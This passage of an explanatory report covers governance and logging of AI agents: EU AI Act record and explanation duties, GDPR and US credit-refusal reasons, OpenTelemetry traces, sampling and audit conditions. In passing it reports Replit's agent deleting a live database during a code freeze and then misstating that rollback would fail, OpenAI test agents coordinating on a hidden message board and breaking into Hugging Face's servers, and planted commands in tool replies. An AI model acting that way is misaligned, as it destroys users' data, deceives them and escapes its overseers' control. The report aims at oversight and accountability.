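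Good figures are scarce because hidden use is hard to count. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a study by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, which sells AI services and has an interest in how companies manage them. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. One said shadow AI was ten times the scale of the older problem of unapproved software. The chief information officer of Boston University estimated that 40 to 50 percent of people there use AI at least weekly, some of them with tools the university doesn't provide. These are executives' impressions and don't establish how common hidden use is.

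The interviews are more informative about its causes. Some organisations still apply review procedures designed for six-month IT projects to work that takes days. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Stricter rules could therefore leave a company with less visibility unless it also speeds up approval.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that aren't on it. This would catch an unapproved agent that tries to log in to the customer database, but not an employee who copies text by hand into a public chatbot.

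### Blocking and recording

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think that security teams should spend their time preventing harm instead of documenting it. A good example for the sceptic is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, rollback did cover database changes.

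Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, and that Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback and adding a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures prevent such a deletion or make it easier to undo, which is what a customer in Lemkin's position would want most, but none of them improves logging.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that a warning achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test could continue. About two weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Another OpenAI team had seen signs of the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident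 in July did not know how significant it was.

The agencies themselves emphasize prevention. In its summary of the guidance, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, lists limiting agents' access before it lists continuous monitoring. AWS's researchers also advise setting security limits outside the agent, because an agent may misinterpret or work around rules in its instructions.

But OpenAI's isolated computers were a form of blocking, and they failed when the agents reached the internet through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. A designer has to anticipate a route to block it, but a broad log can capture routes nobody anticipated. Many blocks also need the same information as a good log. To stop the fraudulent £48,000 payment, the software would have to check who asked for it and under what authority before the money left.

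Whether a company should choose to record an AI agent's actions or restrict them depends mainly on whether it can undo them. If an agent wrongly edits a customer record, recording may be enough, because the company can restore the old values from a log. But the company can't recall an email that a stranger has read, so a rule against sending account numbers, or a person's approval before sending, is worth more than a complete record of the leak. A company that can have only one safeguard for the email agent should probably restrict what the agent can send, though without records it might not learn that the restriction had failed until a customer complained.

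## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

A company can largely decide how much to record about its email agent. A lender that uses a loan model has less choice, because the law can impose two duties on it. A lender can meet either duty without meeting the other, though people often confuse them. The first is to keep records of what the system did, so that the companies involved and their regulators can notice problems. The second is to give reasons to the person affected, so that she can understand the decision and contest it.

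### The systems and dates that the AI Act covers

In the EU, the duty to keep records comes from *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, and applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others are for use in sensitive fields listed in Annex III, including employment, education and access to essential services. Annex III includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a published introduction to the Act, adds that deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system for this purpose.

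*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system used in an Annex III field is not automatically high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. Systems that profile people can't use that exemption, and scoring somebody's finances is profiling, so the loan model is high-risk. The email agent probably isn't, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary office correspondence. The company would still have to deal with the leak under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. If it asked the same agent to sort job applications, the AI Act's record duties could apply. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that each organisation has to work out for itself whether it is the provider or the deployer and whether a workflow is high-risk.

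The record duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems such as the loan model, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered through Annex I. The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

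Some loan models may stay outside the rules for longer. If a high-risk system reached the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same model share this exemption. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private lender that bought a model in 2026 and left it unchanged might never have to. It is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change in design. A lender that avoided retraining to keep the exemption would be relying on a model trained on increasingly outdated economic data.

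### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the main rule in three paragraphs. The first requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The provider has to build in this capability, so a lender's staff could not make up for its absence by writing down scores by hand.

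The second paragraph gives three purposes for the logs. First, they must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or somebody has substantially modified it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* includes the Act's definition of a substantial modification, roughly a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. Connecting the loan model to a new source of data about applicants' spending would be an example. The logs must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

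Beyond these purposes, the Act doesn't specify which events to record. It requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which will differ between a loan model and a surgical robot. *Authorization Architectures* says the Act prescribes outcomes rather than architectures. Even the outcome may be hard to achieve in a workflow with several agents because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, no single log captures the complete decision.

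Article 12 contains no general list of compulsory fields, but many accounts of it supply one. Prediction Guard's *EU AI Act compliance audit log*, a software vendor's guide, lists the data version, model version, decision logic, operator ID and risk flags among the contents of a compliant log. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which presents an AI system for finding gaps in companies' compliance, treats six fields as mandatory, again including an operator ID and risk flags.

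It does contain a list of minimum fields in its third paragraph, but only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. Those logs must show:

- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result.

Article 12 requires logs to name the people overseeing the results only if the product performs remote biometric identification, but a company can easily mistake this for a general rule. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing language-model applications, partly to debug its product and partly to comply with Article 12. Its compliance review still listed a gap, because the log identified customers' organisations but not the individuals overseeing the results. Recording their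 names may be wise even when the law doesn't require it, though the review acknowledged that this could conflict with privacy.

Article 12 does not mention tamper-evidence either. In Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the developer of a log-signing tool recommends signing each action and chaining each signature to the previous one so that any later edit breaks the chain. The developer concludes that any implementation of these principles "will satisfy what Article 12 is getting at". This has some merit, since a log that anybody can rewrite offers poor traceability. A regulator might reach a similar result through Article 15, which sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. But a signed log can still omit the events that matter, so signing alone can't guarantee compliance.

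### Keeping the logs and using them

Article 19 requires providers to store logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. According to the Future of Life Institute and the European Commission's *Article 26*, both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Each must keep only the logs under its own control. If the loan model runs on the provider's servers and the lender receives only a score, the lender has few logs to keep and would depend on the provider if it had to investigate a complaint.

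Six months is a short time to keep a loan model's logs, because borrowers may take years to default and an applicant could easily complain in the seventh month. The appropriate period is probably longer, although data protection law bars lenders from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Banks and other regulated financial institutions store the logs as part of the records they already keep under financial services law.

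Having a retention policy may not be enough. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), most mid-sized companies have one but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. A company that keeps its logs for the required six months but never reads them would violate this duty. If deployers have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Regulated financial institutions meet the monitoring requirement by following the governance rules in financial services law, so a bank may have no separate monitoring procedure for its loan model.

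Much of the logs' usefulness comes from three other articles. Article 13 requires providers to supply the information that deployers need to interpret a system's output. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running, including by intervening and stopping it. Article 72 requires them to monitor their systems after sale. The Digital Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for that monitoring, but the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

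### The draft standards

Companies that want more detail than Article 12 provides are waiting for two standards. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. EN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it and is tied more closely to the Act. VDE, a German engineering association, reports that EN 18229-1 is intended to be harmonised under the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.

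Neither standard was final when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed them in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had just become a final draft, and EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The international standard may have been published since then. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication, but still marks the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the international text as a final draft in early December 2026.

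CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on storage and retention and another on log protection and privacy, so a harmonised standard could add the protection against tampering that Article 12 leaves out. The draft puts the fields for remote biometric identification in a separate chapter, which supports the reading that they are not meant for every high-risk system. According to its cover, the text may change without notice, so a vendor cannot yet truthfully claim that a product complies with the finished standard.

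### Whether logs must cover human oversight

An ordinary log can be complete without showing how people used the system. For example, a loan officer who has to confirm every refusal the model recommends might confirm 300 in an hour. The log would record an officer's review for all 300. To find out that the review was a formality, an investigator would need to know how long each case was open and whether the officer ever overruled the model.

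*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that failures like this make ordinary logs legally inadequate. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. But the paper argues that many serious failures in high-risk work shared by people and AI systems come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. It proposes that logs should also record when authority passes between a person and a system, whether the system kept to its declared role, when people checked its work, how they repaired misunderstandings, and who owned the final decision. The paper considers logs of these workflows "conformance-insufficient" if they lack this information.

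The wording of Article 12 gives this some support. Logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks, and a review that takes twelve seconds could be such an event. But the article mentions the people who verify results only in its list for remote biometric identification. If the general duty already covered every human check, that item would have been largely unnecessary. Article 12 also doesn't mention roles, misunderstandings or who owns a decision. *Authorization Architectures* similarly goes beyond the text when it treats reconstructing the chain of authorisation as a legal obligation for high-risk agents. That chain may often be relevant to a risk, but the article doesn't mention it.

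The duties on human oversight are a better legal basis for these records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies on them, arguing that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. *Agentic process evidence* likewise treats logging and oversight as separate duties. On this reading, the lender with the hurried officer could comply with Article 12 and still breach Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

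The ICML paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The case gives little support to the argument about conformance because it did not concern EU law or a high-risk system, and a screenshot of the chatbot's answer was enough for the tribunal to hold the airline responsible. The proposed records would be more useful in the hiring example, where the employer would need to know whether a recruiter had really considered the candidates the system rejected.

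### The right to reasons in the EU

Lenders in the EU already have to explain automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

Case C-203/22 largely settled what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The customer asked how the agency had reached this result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025),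 the company making the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used and how.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. CDBF, the University of Geneva's centre for banking and financial law, reports that a detailed description of every stage of the decision isn't enough either. A lender therefore can't satisfy the GDPR by sending a refused applicant the full trace of her case.

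The customer might still want some of that detail. According to CDBF, the Vienna court that referred the case thought the customer should receive at least the data behind each factor and the formula behind the score. An expert could use these to check the agency's arithmetic. The Court of Justice asks whether the person can understand and challenge the decision, so somebody has to explain the formula in plain language.

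Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not automatically exclude the right of access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Less than two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about what the ruling meant for credit scoring.

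The right in the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender might not avoid it simply by having an officer approve each refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of the decisions that people and systems make together. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of almost any kind of high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the deployer, even though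 only the provider may know how the model works. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for a fully automated refusal.

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues for a broad reading of Article 86, in which an explanation should give people enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and complain to a regulator. It also says deployers should explain decisions without waiting for a request. Both are recommendations for future guidelines, and Article 86 itself requires neither.

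It is also unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The Digital Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until this is resolved, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

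### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is insufficient for a lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed internal policy.

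A lender must name the principal reasons for its decision, and if it used a scoring system, these must be factors that the system scored. But the official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant. The EU Court requires an explanation of how the company used the data, so the same short notice might satisfy American law but not EU law.

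The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that applied these rules to complex algorithms. The Bureau said that lenders could not be excused from giving reasons because a model was too opaque for them to identify those reasons. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of any circular before relying on it. The duty itself comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it remains even if the guidance is withdrawn.

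### A complete log and a refused applicant

Suppose a lender in the EU refuses an application in March 2028, after the record-keeping duties have begun to apply. Its log contains the following entry, invented for this example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 14:02 |
| Model version | 3.1 |
| Inputs | Income €31,000; card debt €6,500; two late payments |
| Score | 612 |
| Cut-off | 640 |
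| Result | Refused automatically |

The lender also logs errors and changes to the system, stores everything in tamper-evident form for five years, and has staff look for unusual patterns each month. It would have a good case that it meets its duties under Articles 12 and 26.

The applicant then asks the lender why it refused her. If the lender sends her the table, she can see which data the model used but not how it used them. She might reasonably guess that the late payments were to blame. Telling her only that 612 is less than 640 would be accurate, but Regulation B forbids that sort of answer in the United States. Sending her the model's formula instead would conflict with the ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

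To give her a useful answer, the lender has to find out how the model would have scored a different application, which it could do by entering her form again with different figures. Suppose the score rises to 641 when the card debt is €4,000, but only to 618 when the late payments are removed. The lender can then tell her that it used her income, debts and repayment history, that her card debt mattered more than the late payments, and that she would have passed with €2,500 less card debt. It should add that its software automatically refuses everybody who scores below 640, a threshold its managers chose. Different methods of computing these reasons can give different results, but this answer at least gives her something to check and dispute.

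The lender could answer her because it had logged her inputs and the model version. Without that log, it might have run the test on version 3.2 and explained that version's decision instead of the one she received. A lender could also fail by sending her a clear and correct letter and then deleting the log. If she complained to a regulator a month later, the lender would have no record to show that the reasons in the letter were the real ones.

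## How an agent's run is recorded

Engineers usually use logs, traces and metrics to record what a running AI system does. A metric is a number that software measures repeatedly, such as emails sent per hour.

Suppose the email agent is slow one afternoon. A metric shows that the average run now takes 40 seconds instead of 20. A trace of a slow run shows which step took the extra time, and a log entry from that step might contain an error message that explains it. Metrics take little storage because an hourly average takes up the same space whether the agent ran ten times or ten thousand. But an average can't be used to find the one email that disclosed a customer's details.

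### How steps form a tree

*Agent System Operations* (2026) prints a log from a refund workflow in which a planning agent splits a customer's request into a policy check, a refund and a verification. The planning agent's entry includes a trace identifier for that refund. If every agent adds the same identifier to its entries, an investigator can find the entries for that refund among thousands of others. However, the resulting list doesn't show which step started which.

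OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard formats for this kind of data that record how the steps are linked. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that each span carries its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace, and that of its parent, the step that started it. The root span has no parent. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree even if the spans come from different programs in different data centres.

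This works only if each program passes the identifiers on. When the email agent calls the outside service, its request has to include the trace identifier and the identifier of the calling span. If the service ignores them, its spans form a separate trace. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes this problem in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent and the tool's server produced two unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry has since defined how to join them, but both sides have to follow that definition. Dash0, which sells monitoring software, says a crash or network failure can also lose a span, which leaves its children without a visible parent.

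Agents inside one organisation can have the same problem. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), five agents record their model and tool calls in OpenTelemetry's format, but each writes its own log. Anyone following a request from one agent to another has to join the logs first.

### What the standard names cover

Traces from different products are comparable only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes a set of names for generative AI, called semantic conventions. Four of the operations they define cover most of an agent's run.

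| Operation | Step | Main standard details | Recorded only by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` | A process that coordinates several agents | Workflow name | Messages in and out |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Agent's name and version; conversation identifier | Instructions; messages |
| `chat` | One call to a model | Provider; model requested; model that answered; tokens in and out; why the model stopped | Instructions; messages; list of available tools |
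| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | Tool's name; identifier of the call | Arguments sent to the tool; its result |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides the details for agents. A later edition adds the workflow operation, reserved for software that can reliably distinguish a workflow from a single agent. The requested model and the responding model have separate fields because a program may request "gpt-4o" and receive a response from a particular dated version.

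The right-hand column contains nearly everything an investigator would want after a leak. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says recording software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A company can therefore use tracing for months and find out only after a leak that it stored none of the emails involved.

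A company that wants to record the text can put it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store and putting only a reference on the span. Staff who monitor the agent's speed can then see the trace without access to customers' messages.

The standard details for a tool call do not include who requested the action or what permission covered it, and no predefined operation represents human approval. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, treat permission information as a separate category when they compare recording methods. Developers can add the missing details under names they choose, but another company's software will not recognise them.

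The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry set up a working group for them in April 2024 and has revised them repeatedly since. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that this repository still had no official release on 21 August. The conventions' status is "Development", so names may still change. Software that used an older version is supposed to keep producing the old names until its user chooses the new ones.

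Products that advertise support for OpenTelemetry may therefore produce different data. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, reviewed a range of them and found that some replace the standard names with their own, while others use the right names but store numbers as text. A chart that looks up a name the agent's software doesn't use shows zero, with no error message. Groves recommends looking at the raw spans before trusting the charts. Groves works for Datadog, which competes with some of the reviewed products, but anyone can follow this advice.

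### A trace of the email agent

The trace below is invented. An employee has asked the email agent to answer a customer's question about a late delivery. The agent gets the customer's details from a helper agent and the delivery status from an outside service, then drafts and sends the reply.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | Seconds | Tokens in | Tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | `invoke_agent` email agent | 14:01:20.0 | 41.0 | | |
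| B | A | `chat` | 14:01:20.1 | 2.4 | 1,900 | 75 |
| C | A | `invoke_agent` record helper | 14:01:22.6 | 3.0 | | |
| D | C | `chat` | 14:01:22.7 | 1.8 | 640 | 40 |
| E | C | `execute_tool` customer database | 14:01:24.6 | 0.9 | | |
| F | A | `execute_tool` delivery service | 14:01:22.6 | 6.2 | | |
| G | A | `chat` | 14:01:28.9 | 9.1 | 9,400 | 620 |
| H | A | `execute_tool` send email | 14:02:00.2 | 0.7 | | |

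The parents show that the email agent started the helper, which queried the customer database. The start times show that the helper and the delivery service worked at the same time, and that the agent waited for both to finish before it drafted the email. The three model calls took 13.3 of the 41 seconds.

The token counts are a clue to the leak. The agent's first model call received 1,900 tokens and its second received 9,400, so the helper and the delivery service probably returned several thousand tokens between them. One customer's order should take a few hundred. The helper may have fetched far too many records, or the delivery service may have sent back a long reply containing a planted command. It's impossible to tell which from the counts, because both results went into the same model call.

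The record also has a 22-second gap between the end of the draft and the start of sending. The employee may have been reading the draft before approving it, or the message may have been waiting in a queue. Since approval has no standard operation, the company can tell which happened only if its developers added a span for approval.

The trace doesn't include the recipient's address, the text of the email, the records from the database or the name of the employee. It also doesn't show that anything went wrong. The mail program accepted the message, so the span has the default status, which in OpenTelemetry means that it finished without an error. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) similarly notes that a web service's success code isn't evidence that an agent's work was correct. It adds that an agent may fail at step 18 because it read an outdated note from its memory at step 3, and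 that OpenTelemetry's spans don't record how fresh a memory is.

If the company had chosen to store the text, it could read the database query, find the records that came back, and match the offending sentence to one of them. It could also check the delivery service's reply for a planted command. It still could not tell from the record why the model put that sentence in the email, because a parent link shows only which step started another. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and similarly found that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

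### Where to capture the record

The email agent's trace comes from inside the application. Developers either add code that records each step or use a framework that does it for them. The application is the best place to capture prompts and to see which agent started which step, but a trace made there covers only the tools that someone has connected to the recording software. OpenTelemetry asks developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls that automatic recording misses.

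Recording inside the application also covers only the agent's own program. *AgentSight* (2025) describes such tracing as unable to capture what other programs do as a result of the agent's actions. If a coding agent runs a script and the script deletes a folder, the trace may show only that the agent ran the script.

A company can instead record at a gateway, a program that passes requests and replies between the agent and its tools. This works even if the company bought the agent and cannot change its code. In the email case, a gateway could store both the database query and the delivery service's full reply. It misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as notes the agent keeps in its own memory or calls to a tool it reaches by another route. Unless the agent includes a trace identifier in its requests, it may also be impossible to match each request to its run.

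A third way to record a run is through the operating system, where monitoring software can log every program that starts, every file that changes and every network connection, even if the agent's developers didn't think to log them. But *AgentSight* notes that these records lack the context needed to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. For example, the deletion of a thousand files looks the same whether a user asked for a clean-up or an attacker tricked the agent into deleting them.

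The best place to record a run depends on where the agent acts. A coding agent changes files on the computer it runs on, so operating-system records are very useful. The email agent acts mostly through other companies' services, so those records would show little more than an encrypted connection to the mail provider. If the company keeps two kinds of record, it can compare them. An email that appears at the gateway but not in the application's trace is a sign that the trace is incomplete.

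### Keeping only a sample

Busy systems produce more traces than their owners want to store, so many companies keep only a sample. In head sampling, software decides at the start of a run, usually at random, whether to keep its trace. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less can often represent the other 99% very accurately.

A small random sample of runs can show typical behaviour, but it often misses rare faults. Suppose the email agent runs 100,000 times a month and 30 of those runs leak something. If software keeps each run with probability *p*, the chance of keeping at least one of *k* faulty runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 1% sample, the company would have about 1,000 traces, plenty for estimating how long a run takes, but only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of having kept a leak. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to store nearly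 a tenth of all runs.

If a customer reports a leak, a 1% sample of traces has only a 1% chance of including the run that produced her email. Sampling may be good enough for studying an agent's general behaviour, but it is a poor basis for establishing responsibility in individual cases.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a run after it has finished. The company can then keep every run that failed or took unusually long, plus a few ordinary ones for comparison. This is much better at catching crashes, but the email agent's leak involved no error, so a rule based on errors would treat the run as healthy. It would be more useful to keep every run in which the agent wrote to somebody outside the company. Tail sampling also needs enough storage to hold all the spans until the decision is made.

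Many agents don't need sampling. OpenTelemetry suggests that a system may be better off without it if it produces tens of small traces per second or fewer, or if regulations forbid dropping data. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* goes further and advises against sampling calls to models and agents. At 100,000 runs a month, the email agent runs about once every 26 seconds, so the company could easily keep every span. Its main expense would be any text it chose to store with them.

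### Watching a predictive model for drift

A trace adds little for the loan model because its run has only one step. The lender has more reason to worry about drift, a gradual change in the applicants or the economy that makes the model less accurate. The lender can detect drift only by comparing large numbers of records.

Lenders often start with the inputs, using the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands and compare each band's share when they built the model, *e*, with its share now, *a*. The index is the sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*), which is zero if no band's share has changed.

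For example, suppose the share of applicants with card debt below €2,000 has fallen from 50% to 35%, while the share with €2,000 to €5,000 has risen from 30% to 35% and the share with more than €5,000 from 20% to 30%. The three terms are 0.054, 0.008 and 0.041, for a total of about 0.10. A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1 and investigate those above 0.25, so the lender should monitor this change.

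A shift in the inputs is only a warning, because the model may still score the new applicants well. The model may also go wrong while the inputs stay the same, for instance if higher interest rates make the same debts harder to repay. The lender has to look at outcomes to detect this. If the model predicted that 50 of 1,000 borrowers in a certain band would default and 80 did, it is underestimating the risk. This evidence can take years to arrive.

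*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that build and run predictive models, finds that these agents too often detect drift reactively and that retraining still needs a lot of manual oversight. Some products listed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), such as LangSmith, are only for generative AI, while others, such as Superwise, also cover traditional machine learning. A bank that buys a tool to trace its email agent may therefore need another for its loan model.

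An agent's behaviour can change suddenly when a provider updates the model it runs on. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) kept old models running alongside new ones because updates could break its workflows. A company that records which model answered each call can at least check whether a change in its agent's behaviour began with an update.

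### What developers and deployers do in practice

Engineers call the work of running and monitoring agents AgentOps. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) cites a 2024 taxonomy of the tools for it. By August 2025, *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) had compared many products and found that most used the usual metrics, logs and traces, with extra features for testing agents and managing prompts.

The records a deployer gets still vary a lot between products. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (May 2026) compares three coding assistants. VS Code Copilot produced traces, metrics and events. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code produced log events and metrics, with Claude Code's traces still in testing. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that users of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, could fetch only recent log entries, with no traces, searchable history or record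 of costs. The *2025 AI Agent Index* likewise found detailed traces in only a minority of widely used agents.

It is harder to find out how many deployers use the tools they have. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in live or pilot use between April and November 2025. Their main results don't include how many teams keep traces, but they show how teams check their agents. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output and 52% used a language model as a judge. Some teams combined the two by sending experts the cases the judge was least confident about, along with a random sample of the rest.

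In the survey, 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Their traces would be short and fairly easy to read, but much of the checking would happen outside the traces, in approvals that the standard operations don't cover. Only 3% of respondents named governance as their top priority in developing agents, compared with 38% for technical performance. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

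In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets a much higher standard than most of these practices meet. One of its principles for agents, auditability, requires that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. The document came out of a May 2026 meeting of AI companies, academics and government institutes, and it has no legal force.

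It divides the work among the companies involved. Developers should build software that records the agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, its outputs, the outcomes and its reasoning, and that lets users inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs from tampering, and set up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

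A default OpenTelemetry trace falls well short of this because it omits the inputs, parameters and outputs. A company could record most of these by choosing to store the text. The model's reasoning is harder to record because the largest providers give deployers only a summary of it.

The Consensus also calls for recording how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. No setting can provide this, because a trace records what information the model received but not how that information affected it.

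## When a record can serve as evidence

Engineers who read a trace to find out why an agent is slow have no reason to doubt it, and they can run the agent again if a detail is missing. Using a record to settle a dispute over the leaked email is harder, because the company that keeps the record stands to lose from what is in it, and a second run may not repeat what the agent did in the first.

A debugging log may also lack the facts that matter in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not whose request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the message or whether it contained private data. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore distinguishes logs, which are whatever a program outputs, from audit records, which come with rules on access, retention and protection. Tallam similarly wants companies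 to design audit records for investigators and regulators from the start, instead of relabelling ordinary logs.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues argue that an agent system can't be accountable unless it is auditable. Suppose the company hires an auditor to investigate the leak, but the agent's software never stored the database query. Even an excellent auditor couldn't establish who or what was at fault, because the system isn't auditable.

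The claim is too strong if accountability includes legal liability. In the Air Canada case, a passenger's screenshot was enough to establish liability, but the airline would have needed better evidence to find out which part of its system had failed.

Nian and colleagues divide an audit verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part depends on a different condition.

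| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measure | Possible failure in the email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of the necessary details kept for each | The log shows a database query but not its result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record, and how much of the run is missing | The log omits a first draft that a policy check blocked |
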